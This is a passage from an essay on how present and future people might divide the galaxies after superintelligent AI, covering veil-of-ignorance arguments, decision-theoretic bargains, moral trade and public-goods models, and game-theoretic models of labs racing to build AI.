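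Christie Hartley starts from what contemporaries owe one another. Citizens of a liberal democracy are trying to maintain a community of free and equal people, and they expect later people to continue it. To be faithful to this project, they must consider how their actions will affect those later people, who will have the same moral standing when they exist. Hartley's argument doesn't depend on later people giving anything in return, and it would count strongly against a permanent oligarchy of owners. But a present person who didn't share the project could reject the argument.

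Other philosophers conclude that reciprocity can't support these duties. Tiziana Andina treats past, present and future generations as a single political community, which would justify a starting point that includes later people. Kosoy could deny that she belongs to such a community. David Heyd relies on solidarity with future people, which depends on whether we happen to identify with them. Heyd's view is compatible with Kosoy's position, since anyone who feels such solidarity can use her own share to help future people.

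Reciprocity might also favour the wrong beneficiaries, because a duty that depends on what the other side can offer is weakest towards those who most need protection. In a LessWrong discussion of morality as a bargain, one contributor said he felt more loyalty to people alive now than to humanity's potential descendants. He added that if he sought allies among future beings, he would have stronger practical reasons to choose AIs, which would probably be far more powerful.

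### Hubinger's appeal to the veil of ignorance

Hubinger responded to Kosoy with a veil-of-ignorance argument, which doesn't depend on bargaining power. Behind the veil, people choose rules without knowing who they will turn out to be. He wrote that even someone who didn't value other people would do better to choose a rule that didn't give everything to early people, if she chose before knowing whether she was early or late.

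Whether this is true depends on her returns from extra resources. Suppose there are ten galaxies, one early person and nine later people, and she is equally likely to be any of the ten people. If the early person keeps everything, she has a one in ten chance of getting all ten galaxies. If everyone shares equally, she gets one galaxy for certain. With diminishing returns, sharing is better. For example, if the value of her galaxies is the square root of their number, sharing is worth 1 and the gamble is worth about 0.3. With linear returns, both are worth 1, so Hubinger's argument gives her no reason to prefer sharing.

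Kosoy refused to step behind the veil and asked why she should. She accepted that it can make sense to help someone who, had things gone differently, would have been deciding by similar reasoning whether to help her. But early and late people may not be interchangeable. Later people might have minds very different from those of present humans, so it may always have been improbable that Kosoy would be born as one of them and still be herself in the relevant sense, or that one of them would be born in her generation. If so, she has little reason to insure herself against being born late.

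She saw a stronger case for creating people who would have lived early in a different history, and for giving them resources. If different couples had met in 1950, other people might now be about to divide the galaxies and considering whether to create Kosoy. Their situation would be much more like hers. She noted that this argument assumes people can have meaningful preferences about never being born.

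Kosoy also argued that she needn't commit herself now. If decision theory gives a valid reason to give later people more weight, a superintelligent AI acting on her behalf would understand that reason and act on it.

Gurkenglas, another LessWrong user, replied that a future decision can shape the present only if people can predict it. This point matters more for the past-contribution rule than here, because later people take no actions before the division for a promise to influence.

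Gurkenglas's other reply is harder to answer. Most people work out where they are and then act accordingly, but Gurkenglas considered this only an approximation to a better strategy, which is to follow the policy that leads to the multiverse you prefer. The multiverse here includes all the ways history might go. If Kosoy's AI first noted that she was early and then did whatever served her, it would ignore what she might have gained as a late person. It would count those gains only if someone had built it to judge policies without assuming she was early.

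Gurkenglas conceded that Kosoy could keep her present loyalties when choosing behind a veil of ignorance, although doing so might start to feel farcical. If she prefers a multiverse in which people like her control the galaxies, the best policy by her own standards may be to keep the galaxies rather than share them.

Gurkenglas also denied that anyone has a real probability of being born early or late. On this view, the closest thing to a probability is how much your decisions matter from each position. Once colony ships have set out for every star, the fate of the universe is much more certain, so you should expect to be living before then. This weakens Hubinger's argument, because it gives being late much less weight than counting people would. But someone whose choices have very little effect on the world can still have a great deal to lose.

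### Harsanyi's and Rawls's versions of the veil

What people would choose behind the veil depends on what they have to forget. The economist John Harsanyi proposed an impartial observer in 1953 who has an equal chance of taking anyone's place. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain, the observer would also take on that person's tastes and other traits. If there are *n* people with utilities *u₁* to *uₙ*, the observer judges an outcome by its expected utility:

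(*u₁* + *u₂* + … + *uₙ*) / *n*

When the number of people is fixed, the outcome with the highest average utility also has the highest total. Choosing that outcome is close to utilitarianism, but the two match only if utility rises linearly with wellbeing. If utility is the square root of wellbeing, two people with five units each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one with ten and another with none have only 3.2. An observer behind the veil who is averse to risk in this way would prefer the equal distribution, even though total wellbeing is the same.

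Kosoy's worry about whether she would still be herself as a late person doesn't arise for Harsanyi's observer, who has no self to preserve. But this makes the argument less relevant to Kosoy's self-interest, because she knows that she is Kosoy and will never face the observer's lottery. The observer's choice can show her what impartiality requires, but she still has to decide whether to be impartial.

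The result also changes if the number of people isn't fixed. Suppose one plan creates a single person with a wellbeing of 10, and another creates ten people with a wellbeing of 2 each. An observer who was certain to exist would choose the first plan, because its average is 10 instead of 2. An observer who might be any of ten possible people would choose the second. Nine of those people never exist under the first plan, and if they count as zero, its average falls to 1. So whether the veil favours filling the galaxies depends on whether it hides the fact that you exist. Kosoy's doubts about preferences over never being born apply to this step.

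The philosopher John Rawls wanted people to choose principles knowing much less than Harsanyi's observer, who knows everyone's desires and is unaware only of its own identity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls's parties don't know their wealth, talents or religion, or even what they value. They know only general facts about people and societies, and that they will need things such as liberty and income whatever their aims are. Rawls excluded existing desires because unjust institutions may have shaped them. Under these conditions, Kosoy would not know her own loyalties.

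Rawls argued that the parties would choose equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, and would accept economic inequality only if it benefited those who had least. If the parties included everyone who would ever live, these principles would be very hard to reconcile with giving everything to present people. But Rawls's parties all belong to the same generation, though they don't know which one. He thought questions of justice arise between people who can cooperate, and people can't cooperate with generations long dead.

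This restriction gives parties who care only about themselves no reason to save for later generations, because they all belong to one generation and can't change what earlier generations saved for them. In 1971 Rawls assumed that the parties cared about their descendants, as heads of families do. The philosopher Brian Barry objected that a principle of justice should not depend on parental feelings, which people may or may not have.

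Rawls later replaced this assumption with a requirement that the parties choose a savings principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. This is a demanding test for present owners. If people in 1700 had claimed all unused land and every future discovery, and had stayed alive behind unbeatable guards, everyone born since would have depended on their generosity. Present people would hardly want their predecessors to have followed that principle.

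However, Rawls asks each generation to save only a fairly modest amount. People must save until just institutions are secure, and after that they need only preserve those institutions for later people. A tiny fraction of the stars could provide enough resources for this. But just institutions also include equal political liberties, which a permanent ruling class of owners would violate even if it provided well for everyone else. The savings principle might therefore require present people to share power more than wealth.

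Rawls also held that people should leave their descendants at least the equivalent of what they received. If that includes the untouched galaxies, present people would have to pass on nearly all of them, or something of equal value, but they could keep the galaxies if it includes only the buildings, knowledge and institutions their ancestors made. Rawls had neither case in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he mostly assumed a constant number of future people, so his principle gives little guidance on how many people to create.

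An agreement behind the veil also can't enforce itself. Gentile and Sacconi note that if one generation ignores the savings principle, later generations can't correct the injustice. Ronald Dworkin objected that an imaginary agreement doesn't bind anyone, and Rawls accepted this. He meant the veil to help people work out what their own convictions about justice imply, so it can show someone who already believes in fairness between generations that she is being inconsistent. It doesn't answer Kosoy's "Why should I?" for anyone who lacks that belief.

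### Bargains with people who do not exist yet

Some decision theories might give Kosoy a reason to share that doesn't depend on fairness. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, a person should follow the policy that would have seemed best before she learned her situation, even when doing so leaves her worse off. The counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment by Vladimir Nesov, illustrates this.

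A perfectly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he pays you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid him after heads. The coin has landed heads. Paying now will simply cost you $100. But before the toss, the policy of paying was worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

while the policy of refusing was worth nothing. Updateless decision theory therefore tells you to pay. Critics think it is absurd to hand over money after learning that you can't benefit.

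Being born early could be like seeing the coin land heads. Suppose that sharing would cost an early person 1 unit of value, because her returns diminish, and that a share would be worth 100 units to a late person. Let *p* be the chance, judged from before she knew her place, that she would be late. Let *r* be the chance that early people would then share with her because their policy matched hers. She should share if

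*p* × *r* × 100 > (1 − *p*) × 1

If she was equally likely to be early or late, *r* needs to be only a little over 1 per cent. If her chance of being late was one in a thousand, she should keep everything even if *r* is 100 per cent. Kosoy's claim that early and late people are too different amounts to saying that *p* or *r* is very small. With linear returns, the loss and the gain might be equal, and *p* would need to be much larger.

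The coin toss also has two features that the real case may lack. Its odds are known to be even, whereas nobody has shown how to assign a probability to being born in another century. And the predictor makes the payment depend on your policy, but nobody in 1800 decided whether to leave the stars alone by predicting what Kosoy would do with them. A superintelligence might be able to make such predictions in a history where she was born late, so the bargain isn't impossible. But she would need some reason to think that early people in that history would consult the prediction and act on it.

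Superrationality is a simpler idea, which Douglas Hofstadter proposed in the 1980s. If two players know that they reason in the same way, each can expect the other to make the same choice. In the game between Kosoy and the utilitarian, they should then compare 0.5 with 0.4 and leave each other alone. If the chance that they choose alike is *q*, holding back is better when

0.5 × *q* > 0.4 × *q* + 0.9 × (1 − *q*)

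which means that *q* must exceed 90 per cent. People with opposed values may not be so similar. Evidential cooperation in large worlds extends this reasoning to distant agents who face similar choices, and so concerns trade between people with different values.

Superrationality gives Kosoy little reason to share with later people, because they don't get a matching choice about what to give her. They might decide how to treat people born after them, but that would not benefit her. Even if her decision were evidence of how generous her predecessors had been, she already knows what they left her, so her choice can't give her better news about it. She would set that knowledge aside only if she reasoned updatelessly.

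Program equilibrium relies on inspection rather than similarity. In Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 model, each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before it acts. Suppose both submit a program that leaves the other player's half alone if the two programs are identical and contests it otherwise. Each player then gets 0.5. A player who switches to a different program provokes a contest and gets at most 0.4, so neither has a reason to switch. AIs acting for present people might be able to keep such a bargain without a court to enforce it.

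Later people have no program to submit when the resources are divided. An owner's AI could still inspect the design of a mind before creating it, and might promise resources to one that would reliably do something in return, such as keep the owner company or uphold the owner's laws. This would be a real bargain with someone who didn't exist yet. But the owner could choose among countless designs, and would have no selfish reason to offer more than the least demanding of them would accept.

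## Models of what people with different values would trade

People who receive shares at the same time can bargain on better terms than someone who doesn't exist yet, because each has something the others want. Under Kosoy's proposal, everyone would get a share and use it to pursue their own ideals. How the galaxies were used would then depend on what the owners traded and what they agreed to pool their shares for.

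### Moral trade

Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to the poor. For a small inconvenience, Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for a cause he values. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. Both think the world is better for this exchange, which Ord calls moral trade and which was possible only because their moral views differ.

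Owners of galaxies could make similar deals. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives an example in which most people want a pleasant civilisation near home, and a minority of utilitarians want to fill as much of space as possible with happy lives. The majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy. Each group then has almost everything it wants, even if the minority is tiny. People could also gain from trade because some are more patient than others, or more willing to accept a galaxy that aliens might already occupy.

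Ord thinks that lack of trust is the main obstacle to these trades. Victoria has to believe that Paul has stopped eating meat, which she could check, and that he wouldn't have stopped anyway, which is much harder to verify. In a trade over galaxies, AI guards might ensure that an owner keeps her side of the deal. But she could still falsely claim that she had planned to leave her galaxy empty, and charge a utilitarian for settling it.

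### When one side is easily satisfied

The gains from trade depend heavily on whether returns diminish. Suppose A and B each have a 50 per cent chance of ending up in control of everything. A has sharply diminishing returns, and the value he places on a share *s* of the total is

ln(1 + 1,000,000*s*) / ln(1,000,001)

The formula gives 0 if he gets nothing and 1 if he gets everything. B has linear returns, so the value she places on a share is simply the share itself. If they gamble, each has an expected value of 0.5. A would be equally happy with a certain share that satisfies

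1 + 1,000,000*s* = √1,000,001 ≈ 1,000

which makes *s* about 0.001. He would give up his even chance of controlling everything for a guaranteed 0.1 per cent, or about 20 million galaxies. B would keep the other 99.9 per cent, and her expected value would almost double. B would accept any share above half, so the two could settle on many different divisions.

| A's share | Value to A | Value to B |
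|---|---|---|
| No deal, even gamble | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| 1% | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.50 |

If both had returns like A's, an equal split would give each 0.95. If both had linear returns, their payoffs would always add up to 1, so no division could make both better off than the gamble.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, turn the first case into a policy. They look for measures that people with very different politics would have more reason to support if superintelligence were coming. One is to satisfy all widely tolerable values that need only limited resources, as soon as doing so would take a minute fraction of all resources. *Convergence and Compromise* makes the same recommendation. A society that followed it could give A, and millions of people with other modest wishes, nearly all they wanted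 and still leave B almost everything.

The policy, like Shulman and Bostrom's offer of 0.01 per cent to humans, does little for people whose selfish wishes have linear returns. If most owners have such wishes, generosity that uses few resources won't settle the dispute between present and later people.

### Whether returns are really linear

Hubinger argued in June 2023 that people should treat whatever they ultimately value as having linear returns, even if they think its value diminishes as the total grows. His example of something to value was happy people. He accepts the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which our universe is one of an enormous number. Suppose *M* happy people exist in the others, and we can add *n* here. If the value of happy people rises only with the logarithm of their number, the value we add is

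ln(*M* + *n*) − ln(*M*) = ln(1 + *n*/*M*) ≈ *n*/*M*

As long as *n* is tiny compared with *M*, adding twice as many people here is worth almost exactly twice as much. If *M* were 10³⁰ and we could add 10²⁰ people, adding another 10²⁰ would be worth the same as adding the first 10²⁰, to within one part in 10 billion. A person could avoid this conclusion by caring about the number of happy people in each universe separately, but Hubinger thought that was like caring about the number per acre.

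The argument doesn't apply to A if he wants the galaxies for his own comfort, since the luxuries of people in other universes do nothing for him. Wei Dai's earlier writing gives grounds to doubt it even for people with wider concerns. In 2009 Dai imagined that our world was a simulation with 100 identical copies, whose operators were running out of money. They could keep one copy for certain, or take a 1 per cent chance of saving all 100 and otherwise lose them all. If returns are linear in the number of copies, the two options are equally good. Dai preferred the certain option and guessed that most people would too. If exact duplicates add little value, and a vast multiverse already contains nearly every kind of happy life, another happy galaxy here might add little.

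Dai raised a different problem in 2014. He imagined a utilitarian and an egoist who don't yet know whether the universe can support a modest amount of computation or a vastly larger amount. The utilitarian cares so much more about the larger universe that he would promise the egoist all his money if the universe turned out to be small, in return for a tenth of that amount if it turned out to be large. Our universe now looks like the small one. A person who is partly selfish and partly utilitarian might therefore conclude that, under such a trade, her resources should go to her selfish values. Hubinger's formula has a similar implication, because it makes the value of each extra person proportional to 1/*M*. Returns can therefore be linear and still too small to compete with a person's other wishes.

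Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues that very rich people will quickly satisfy any wishes with diminishing returns, then spend the rest of their wealth on wishes with linear returns, if they have any. People without such wishes will tend to exchange large, risky claims for small, safe ones, as A did. People like B could therefore end up owning most of the galaxies, even if most people resemble A.

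People like B have little to offer one another. If two of them own a galaxy each, a deal can at most double what either has, by making both galaxies suit her perfectly. Usually even that is impossible. *Convergence and Compromise* expects most people with linear views to want something so specific that a compromise would lose most of the value, though a galaxy designed for bliss might also be made wise with little loss of bliss. Similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. Two people who agree that worship is all-important but believe in different gods have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

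### Goods that everyone values a little

Owners with linear returns might gain far more if they all paid for something they all valued. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Forethought's model shows how such a good could attract most of a society's spending even if everyone cared about it very little.

In the model, 10 billion people live in a world with $100 trillion of resources. They can buy basics such as food and shelter. They can also pay for private projects that nobody else values, such as simulations of themselves. The third option is a shared good that everyone values, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people. Everything costs $1 a unit. Each person's utility is

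√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

where *x* is her spending on basics, *y* is her spending on private projects, and *g* is the whole society's spending on the shared good. Her next dollar adds 1/(2√*x*) to her utility if she spends it on basics, 0.025 on private projects, and 5 × 10⁻¹² on the shared good. She therefore cares 5 billion times as much about her private projects as about the shared good.

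Suppose one ruler owns everything. He buys basics until another dollar of them adds only 0.025:

1/(2√*x*) = 0.025, which means *x* = $400

The rest goes to his private projects, because a dollar there always adds more than a dollar spent on the shared good.

If 10 billion people have $10,000 each and act separately, each spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on private projects. Nobody pays for the shared good, since one person's dollar still buys only a dollar's worth of it.

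Now suppose they agree that each will pay a dollar if all the others do. Giving up one dollar then brings $10 billion of spending on the shared good, which adds

10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05

to each person's utility, or twice what private projects add. Everyone stops buying private projects, and buys basics only until another dollar of them adds 0.05, which happens at $100. The remaining $9,900 from each person goes to the shared good.

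| Arrangement | Basics | Private projects | Shared good | Utility of each owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 | 2.5 trillion |
| 10 billion owners acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 260 |
| 10 billion owners who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 |

The agreement nearly doubles everyone's utility, by their own standards. Nobody has to become a utilitarian, so Kosoy could accept it without giving up her principles. But at least 5 billion people must take part, because with fewer, the shared good would add less utility than private projects do. Forethought thinks people may value their private aims a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and considers a few billion times somewhat plausible. If the lower figures are right, much smaller groups could make the deal work. This is an argument for spreading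 ownership widely, as equal shares would, provided the owners can coordinate.

### Getting everyone to pay

Each person would do even better if everyone else paid and she didn't. She could spend $400 on basics and $9,600 on private projects and still enjoy the shared good that the others funded, for a utility of 755 instead of 505. If everyone did this, each person's utility would fall back to 260. Refusing to pay is therefore defection in the game theory sense, even though the person who refuses is only keeping her own money.

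A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs would remove the temptation to let others pay, because one refusal would end the deal. But one stubborn or confused person among 10 billion could then block it. A contract that needs only 90 per cent of people to sign is harder to block, but it lets some people benefit without paying. Forethought works through a case with 1,000 people who each value a dollar spent on the shared good at one cent. If at least 900 sign, each signer pays $1, and any payments beyond the first 900 are wasted. Everyone gets $9 of value from the $900, so a signer gains $8 and a non-signer gains $9.

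A signature changes the outcome only if exactly 899 other people sign. People are willing to go either way when

8 × (chance that exactly 899 others sign) = (chance that 900 or more others sign)

This happens when each person signs with a probability of about 89.5 per cent, and the contract then succeeds only about a third of the time. If 100 million people each valued a shared dollar at a tenth of a cent, the contract would succeed 99 per cent of the time. If they each valued a shared dollar at a thousandth of a cent, the contract would almost never succeed, even though each signer would pay $1 for $900 of value.

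Superintelligent advisers could make contracts easy to write and hard to break, but they might also create new ways to avoid paying for a shared good. An owner who expected to be asked for money could alter her own mind so that she no longer cared about the good. The organisers would see that she had no reason to sign and leave her out. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to pay. Forethought hasn't found a voluntary scheme that clearly avoids these problems, and concludes that governments with the power to tax are the best solution so far.

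Kosoy's objection applies again to taxation. In the model, if the government took $9,900 from someone who cared nothing for the shared good, her utility would fall from 260 to 10. Forethought concedes that governments charge people for public goods whether they value them or not. A government would also need enormous power to collect taxes from other galaxies, and that power would bring the dangers of autocracy.

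### Marglin and Sen on providing for the future

Forethought credits Milton Friedman with first noticing moral public goods. In the early 1960s other economists applied much the same reasoning to later generations, in a debate about discount rates, the yearly rates at which governments mark down future benefits when deciding what to build. Robinson (1990), in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, notes that American federal agencies had to use a rate of 10 per cent. At that rate, a benefit in 50 years counts for less than 1 per cent of the same benefit today, and a benefit in a century for less than a ten-thousandth.

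Some economists thought that a democratic government should discount the future as its citizens do in their private decisions. Robinson points out that David Hume and Jeremy Bentham saw people's impatience as a reason for government not to do this. Hume thought that people's preference for whatever is near caused some of their worst mistakes, and that governments existed partly to correct it.

Stephen Marglin wanted governments to follow only present citizens' preferences, but he showed in 1963 that those citizens might still agree to require one another to provide more for the future than any of them would alone. Suppose 100 people can each put $1 into a fund for later people, and each values a dollar for later people at 2 cents. Nobody will contribute alone, because they would pay $1 for something they value at 2 cents. But if all 100 contribute, each pays $1 towards a $100 fund that they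 value at $2, so they would all vote for a compulsory levy.

Amartya Sen, who had described a similar case in 1961, called this the isolation paradox. In 1967 he distinguished it from an assurance problem, in which people will contribute as long as they trust others to do the same. The isolation paradox requires enforcement, because each person would rather keep her dollar even if she knew that everyone else had paid.

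The result depends on how much people care about their contemporaries. If each of the 100 contributors also valued every other contributor's spending at 2 cents per dollar, the levy would cost each of them $1 plus 99 × $0.02, or $2.98, for a benefit of $2. They would vote against it unless the fund grew enough before later people received it. This matters less when the resources are galaxies, since few people would care whether a neighbour had a billion stars or one fewer.

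Marglin's argument reduces the disagreement between Kosoy and Hubinger. Someone can believe that only present people have the right to decide and still support a compulsory contribution to later people. Kosoy has said she isn't indifferent to others, so she might vote for one. She would still have a complaint if the majority set the contribution far above what she would have agreed to.

### Other preferences, and shared aims that aren't worth having

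Forethought's results depend on the shape of people's preferences. The table gives the share of all resources that would go to the shared good in simple examples with four kinds of preference.

| Preferences | One ruler | Many owners acting separately | Many owners who coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear for private projects and the shared good, as above | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Square-root returns for both (100 people, utility √*x* + 0.1√*g*) | 1% | 0.01% | 50% |
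| One galaxy for oneself, then only the shared good (8 billion people, 20 billion galaxies) | Nearly 100% | 60% | 60% |
| A fixed 1% for the shared good, whatever it costs | 1% | 1% | 1% |

With square-root returns, a lone ruler gives more to the shared good than separate owners do, because he soon runs out of good private uses for his money, while 100 people have 100 sets of private wishes to satisfy. Coordination more than makes up for this, except in the third row when people care so little about the shared good that they would keep their own galaxies even if all 8 billion could make a deal to give them up. In that case, spreading ownership means about 8 billion fewer galaxies go to the shared good.

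The last row may be the most realistic. Forethought observes that people rarely move much of their spending to a charity when they learn that it does far more good per dollar than they thought. If owners of galaxies behaved the same way, making the shared good 10 billion times cheaper would not lead them to spend more on it. Later people could still do well, since 1 per cent of the endowment is 200 million galaxies.

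An agreement can also direct resources to something worthless. Many people might want to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, or to leave huge regions of space as nature reserves, which a utilitarian would consider empty of value. Forethought thinks private consumption would be better than either. People may also coordinate within a smaller group. A nationalist who values his country's good 100 times as much as the world's gets more from a deal with 1 billion compatriots than from one with all 10 billion people, because 100 × 1 billion is more than 1 × 10 billion. If all the parties are human, they might devote resources to societies of happy humans when other minds could get much more joy from the same resources.

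### Cooperation with people too far away to meet

Evidential cooperation in large worlds might avoid the need for taxes or contracts. It applies superrationality to the huge numbers of people and other agents in the universe, or a multiverse, who may make decisions much as we do. We can't affect them, but our choices are evidence about theirs. Under evidential decision theory, we should choose the action that would be evidence of the best outcome.

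If an owner spends a dollar on her private project, she learns that similar agents have probably spent theirs on their own projects, which are worth nothing to her unless the agents are exact copies of her. If she spends it on something they all value, she learns that they have probably done the same, and she values everything they pay for. The effective return on her dollar is multiplied by roughly

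(similar agents who share her public aims) / (similar agents who share her private aims)

In Forethought's model, this multiplier must exceed 5 billion before she prefers the shared good. Weak evidence could be enough if there are many distant agents. If no one else shared her private aims and each agent's choice had only a 1 per cent correlation with hers, 500 billion agents would be enough. The two suspects in the prisoner's dilemma need a much closer resemblance because each has only one partner.

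Free-riding would no longer make sense, because an owner who kept her money would expect the others to keep theirs too. The same reasoning would apply equally to a ruler who owned everything, since his partners would live elsewhere. The distribution of power on Earth would then matter much less to whether shared goods got funded.

This depends on large assumptions. Many decision theorists think you should consider only what your action causes, and an owner's actions here cause nothing in a universe she can't reach. It is also unclear how many distant agents reason like her but want different things for themselves. Forethought's researchers disagree about this, and so about the size of the multiplier. If people who reason alike mostly share the same private aims, the gain could be small.

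The shared aims might also be disappointing. Civilisations advanced enough to cooperate in this way might all value survival, growth and knowledge because these helped them become advanced. An owner who spent resources on such aims would help later people only if those people also benefited from survival and growth. A more reassuring possibility is that agents with very different bodies and histories would agree only on something of real value.

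### Threats and bans

Trade can also make the future worse. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals, and Bob, who cares about them a great deal. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Refusing is worse for Bob than giving in, but either way he ends up worse off than if Alice had never existed. Someone who owned galaxies could threaten to create billions of suffering digital minds.

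Ordinary moral trade can also turn into threats. Ord worries that someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start doing it so that others will pay him to stop. He expects people to stop offering money if the offers do more harm than good. That would discourage someone who was bluffing for profit, but not someone who had already committed himself to carrying out the threat.

Even rare threats could undo most of the good that trade does. Suppose one galaxy full of torment cancels out the value of 99 happy ones. If people carried out threats in 1 per cent of galaxies, the total value of the future would be zero. On views that give suffering even more weight, the future could be worse than nothing. Threats that nobody carries out also do damage, because people with good values may be less willing to make threats and could lose most of their resources to people who do make them. If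 threats could be prevented, *Convergence and Compromise* predicts that trade would give most moral views nearly everything they want, with linear views as the main exception.

The essay makes a rough guess about how much people with the best values could control. If one person in *N* wants to promote what is truly good, such people might make up about 10/*N* of those with roughly linear returns, since altruists are unusually likely to hold linear views today. If owners with linear returns bought nearly everything, altruists making up 2 per cent of people could end up with about 20 per cent of resources, the upper end of Greenblatt's estimate for tradable equal shares. The proportion would be lower if wealth or reflection also gave many selfish people linear aims.

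AI guards could refuse to enforce contracts that contained threats, and could inspect galaxies for tormented minds. But Forethought isn't sure that people with opposed values would ever agree on a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. The guards would also need a definition of a threat. If an owner said she would leave her galaxy empty unless a utilitarian paid her, she might be making a threat or an honest offer.

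A majority could also forbid whatever a minority most wants to buy. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this with laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might see as banning the best goods money can buy. Voters who found vast populations of blissful digital minds distasteful could outlaw them in every galaxy, including those utilitarians had bought. A government strong enough to tax distant owners to fund shared goods could also enforce such a ban.

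## Models of the race each rule would set off, and of agreements to avoid it

Owners could trade with or threaten one another only after the division, but people will prepare for it much earlier, and what they do will depend on the rule they expect. If the owners of AI inherit the galaxies, companies and governments have a reason to race to own the AI. If everyone gets an equal share, groups have a reason to increase the number of people who share their ideals. If nobody can enforce a division in space, the galaxies will go to whoever reaches them first, whatever people agreed on Earth.

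### The race to own the AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest in which *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

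A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and its AI would now be more dangerous, which costs *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

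*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, they choose full safety. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 0.5, safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent.

Now suppose the winner has to give the loser a fraction *f* of the prize. Winning brings 1 − *f* and losing brings *f*, so the gain from winning falls from 1 to 1 − 2*f*. Enmity is this gain divided by what the winner keeps, or (1 − 2*f*)/(1 − *f*). The model's formulas then give these risks of disaster for two teams with *µ* = 0.5:

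| Loser's fraction | Gain from winning | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 72% | 82% | 81% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 63% | 80% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 25% | 75% | 52% |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0% | 68% | 8% |

Giving the loser a small share hardly reduces the risk. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk disappears only if the loser gets at least 43 per cent. When each team knows only its own capability, even a nearly equal split leaves a high risk, because a team that took slightly more care would lose to a weaker, more careless rival.

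These figures assume linear returns. One man in the earlier example of moral trade would exchange an even chance of controlling everything for a guaranteed 0.1 per cent. If both teams had his sharply diminishing returns and knew nothing about capabilities, a guarantee of about 3 per cent would be enough for full safety. Modest sharing could therefore be enough to make a race safe between people who want comfortable lives, but not between people who want as many galaxies as they can get.

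The ownership rule puts *f* close to zero. Equal shares would remove the prize if each team trusted the other to honour them after winning. The best-use rule removes the personal prize but may not remove the enmity, because a team might fear that its rivals would give the AI a terrible theory of value. The past-contribution rule could increase the gain from winning if judges credited the winner with saving the world.

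Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities. A leading team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, with *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams cut precautions and a weak team rarely beats four others.

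### Later models of the same race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the prospect of losing everything does not necessarily make racers careful. A racer compares launching first with letting a rival launch. If the catastrophe would be just as bad either way, it cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the advantage of being first.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful because its model lets both sides pause. A player who wins safely gets 1 and one who loses safely gets 1 − *W*, so *W* plays the same role as enmity. In a simplified version, the players are evenly matched, and a lone racer is certain to win but has only an 85 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, the paper's figure for the safety of racing. A lone racer therefore expects 0.85, while each player expects 1 − *W*/2 if both pause, so racing alone is the worse choice when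 *W* is below 0.3. If the prize were divisible, the loser would have to get more than about 41 per cent of it for this to hold.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to calculate how much of the hurry among three competing laboratories comes from the prize. In the main example, racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, set to maximise their joint payoff, would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent.

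The laboratories hurry because they compete for commercial leadership and because each bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates. Removing the competition before addressing the second cause closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit. Removing it second closes less, and the average over both orders is 65 per cent. These figures assume a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If the chance is 25 per cent, they fall to 69 and 44 per cent.

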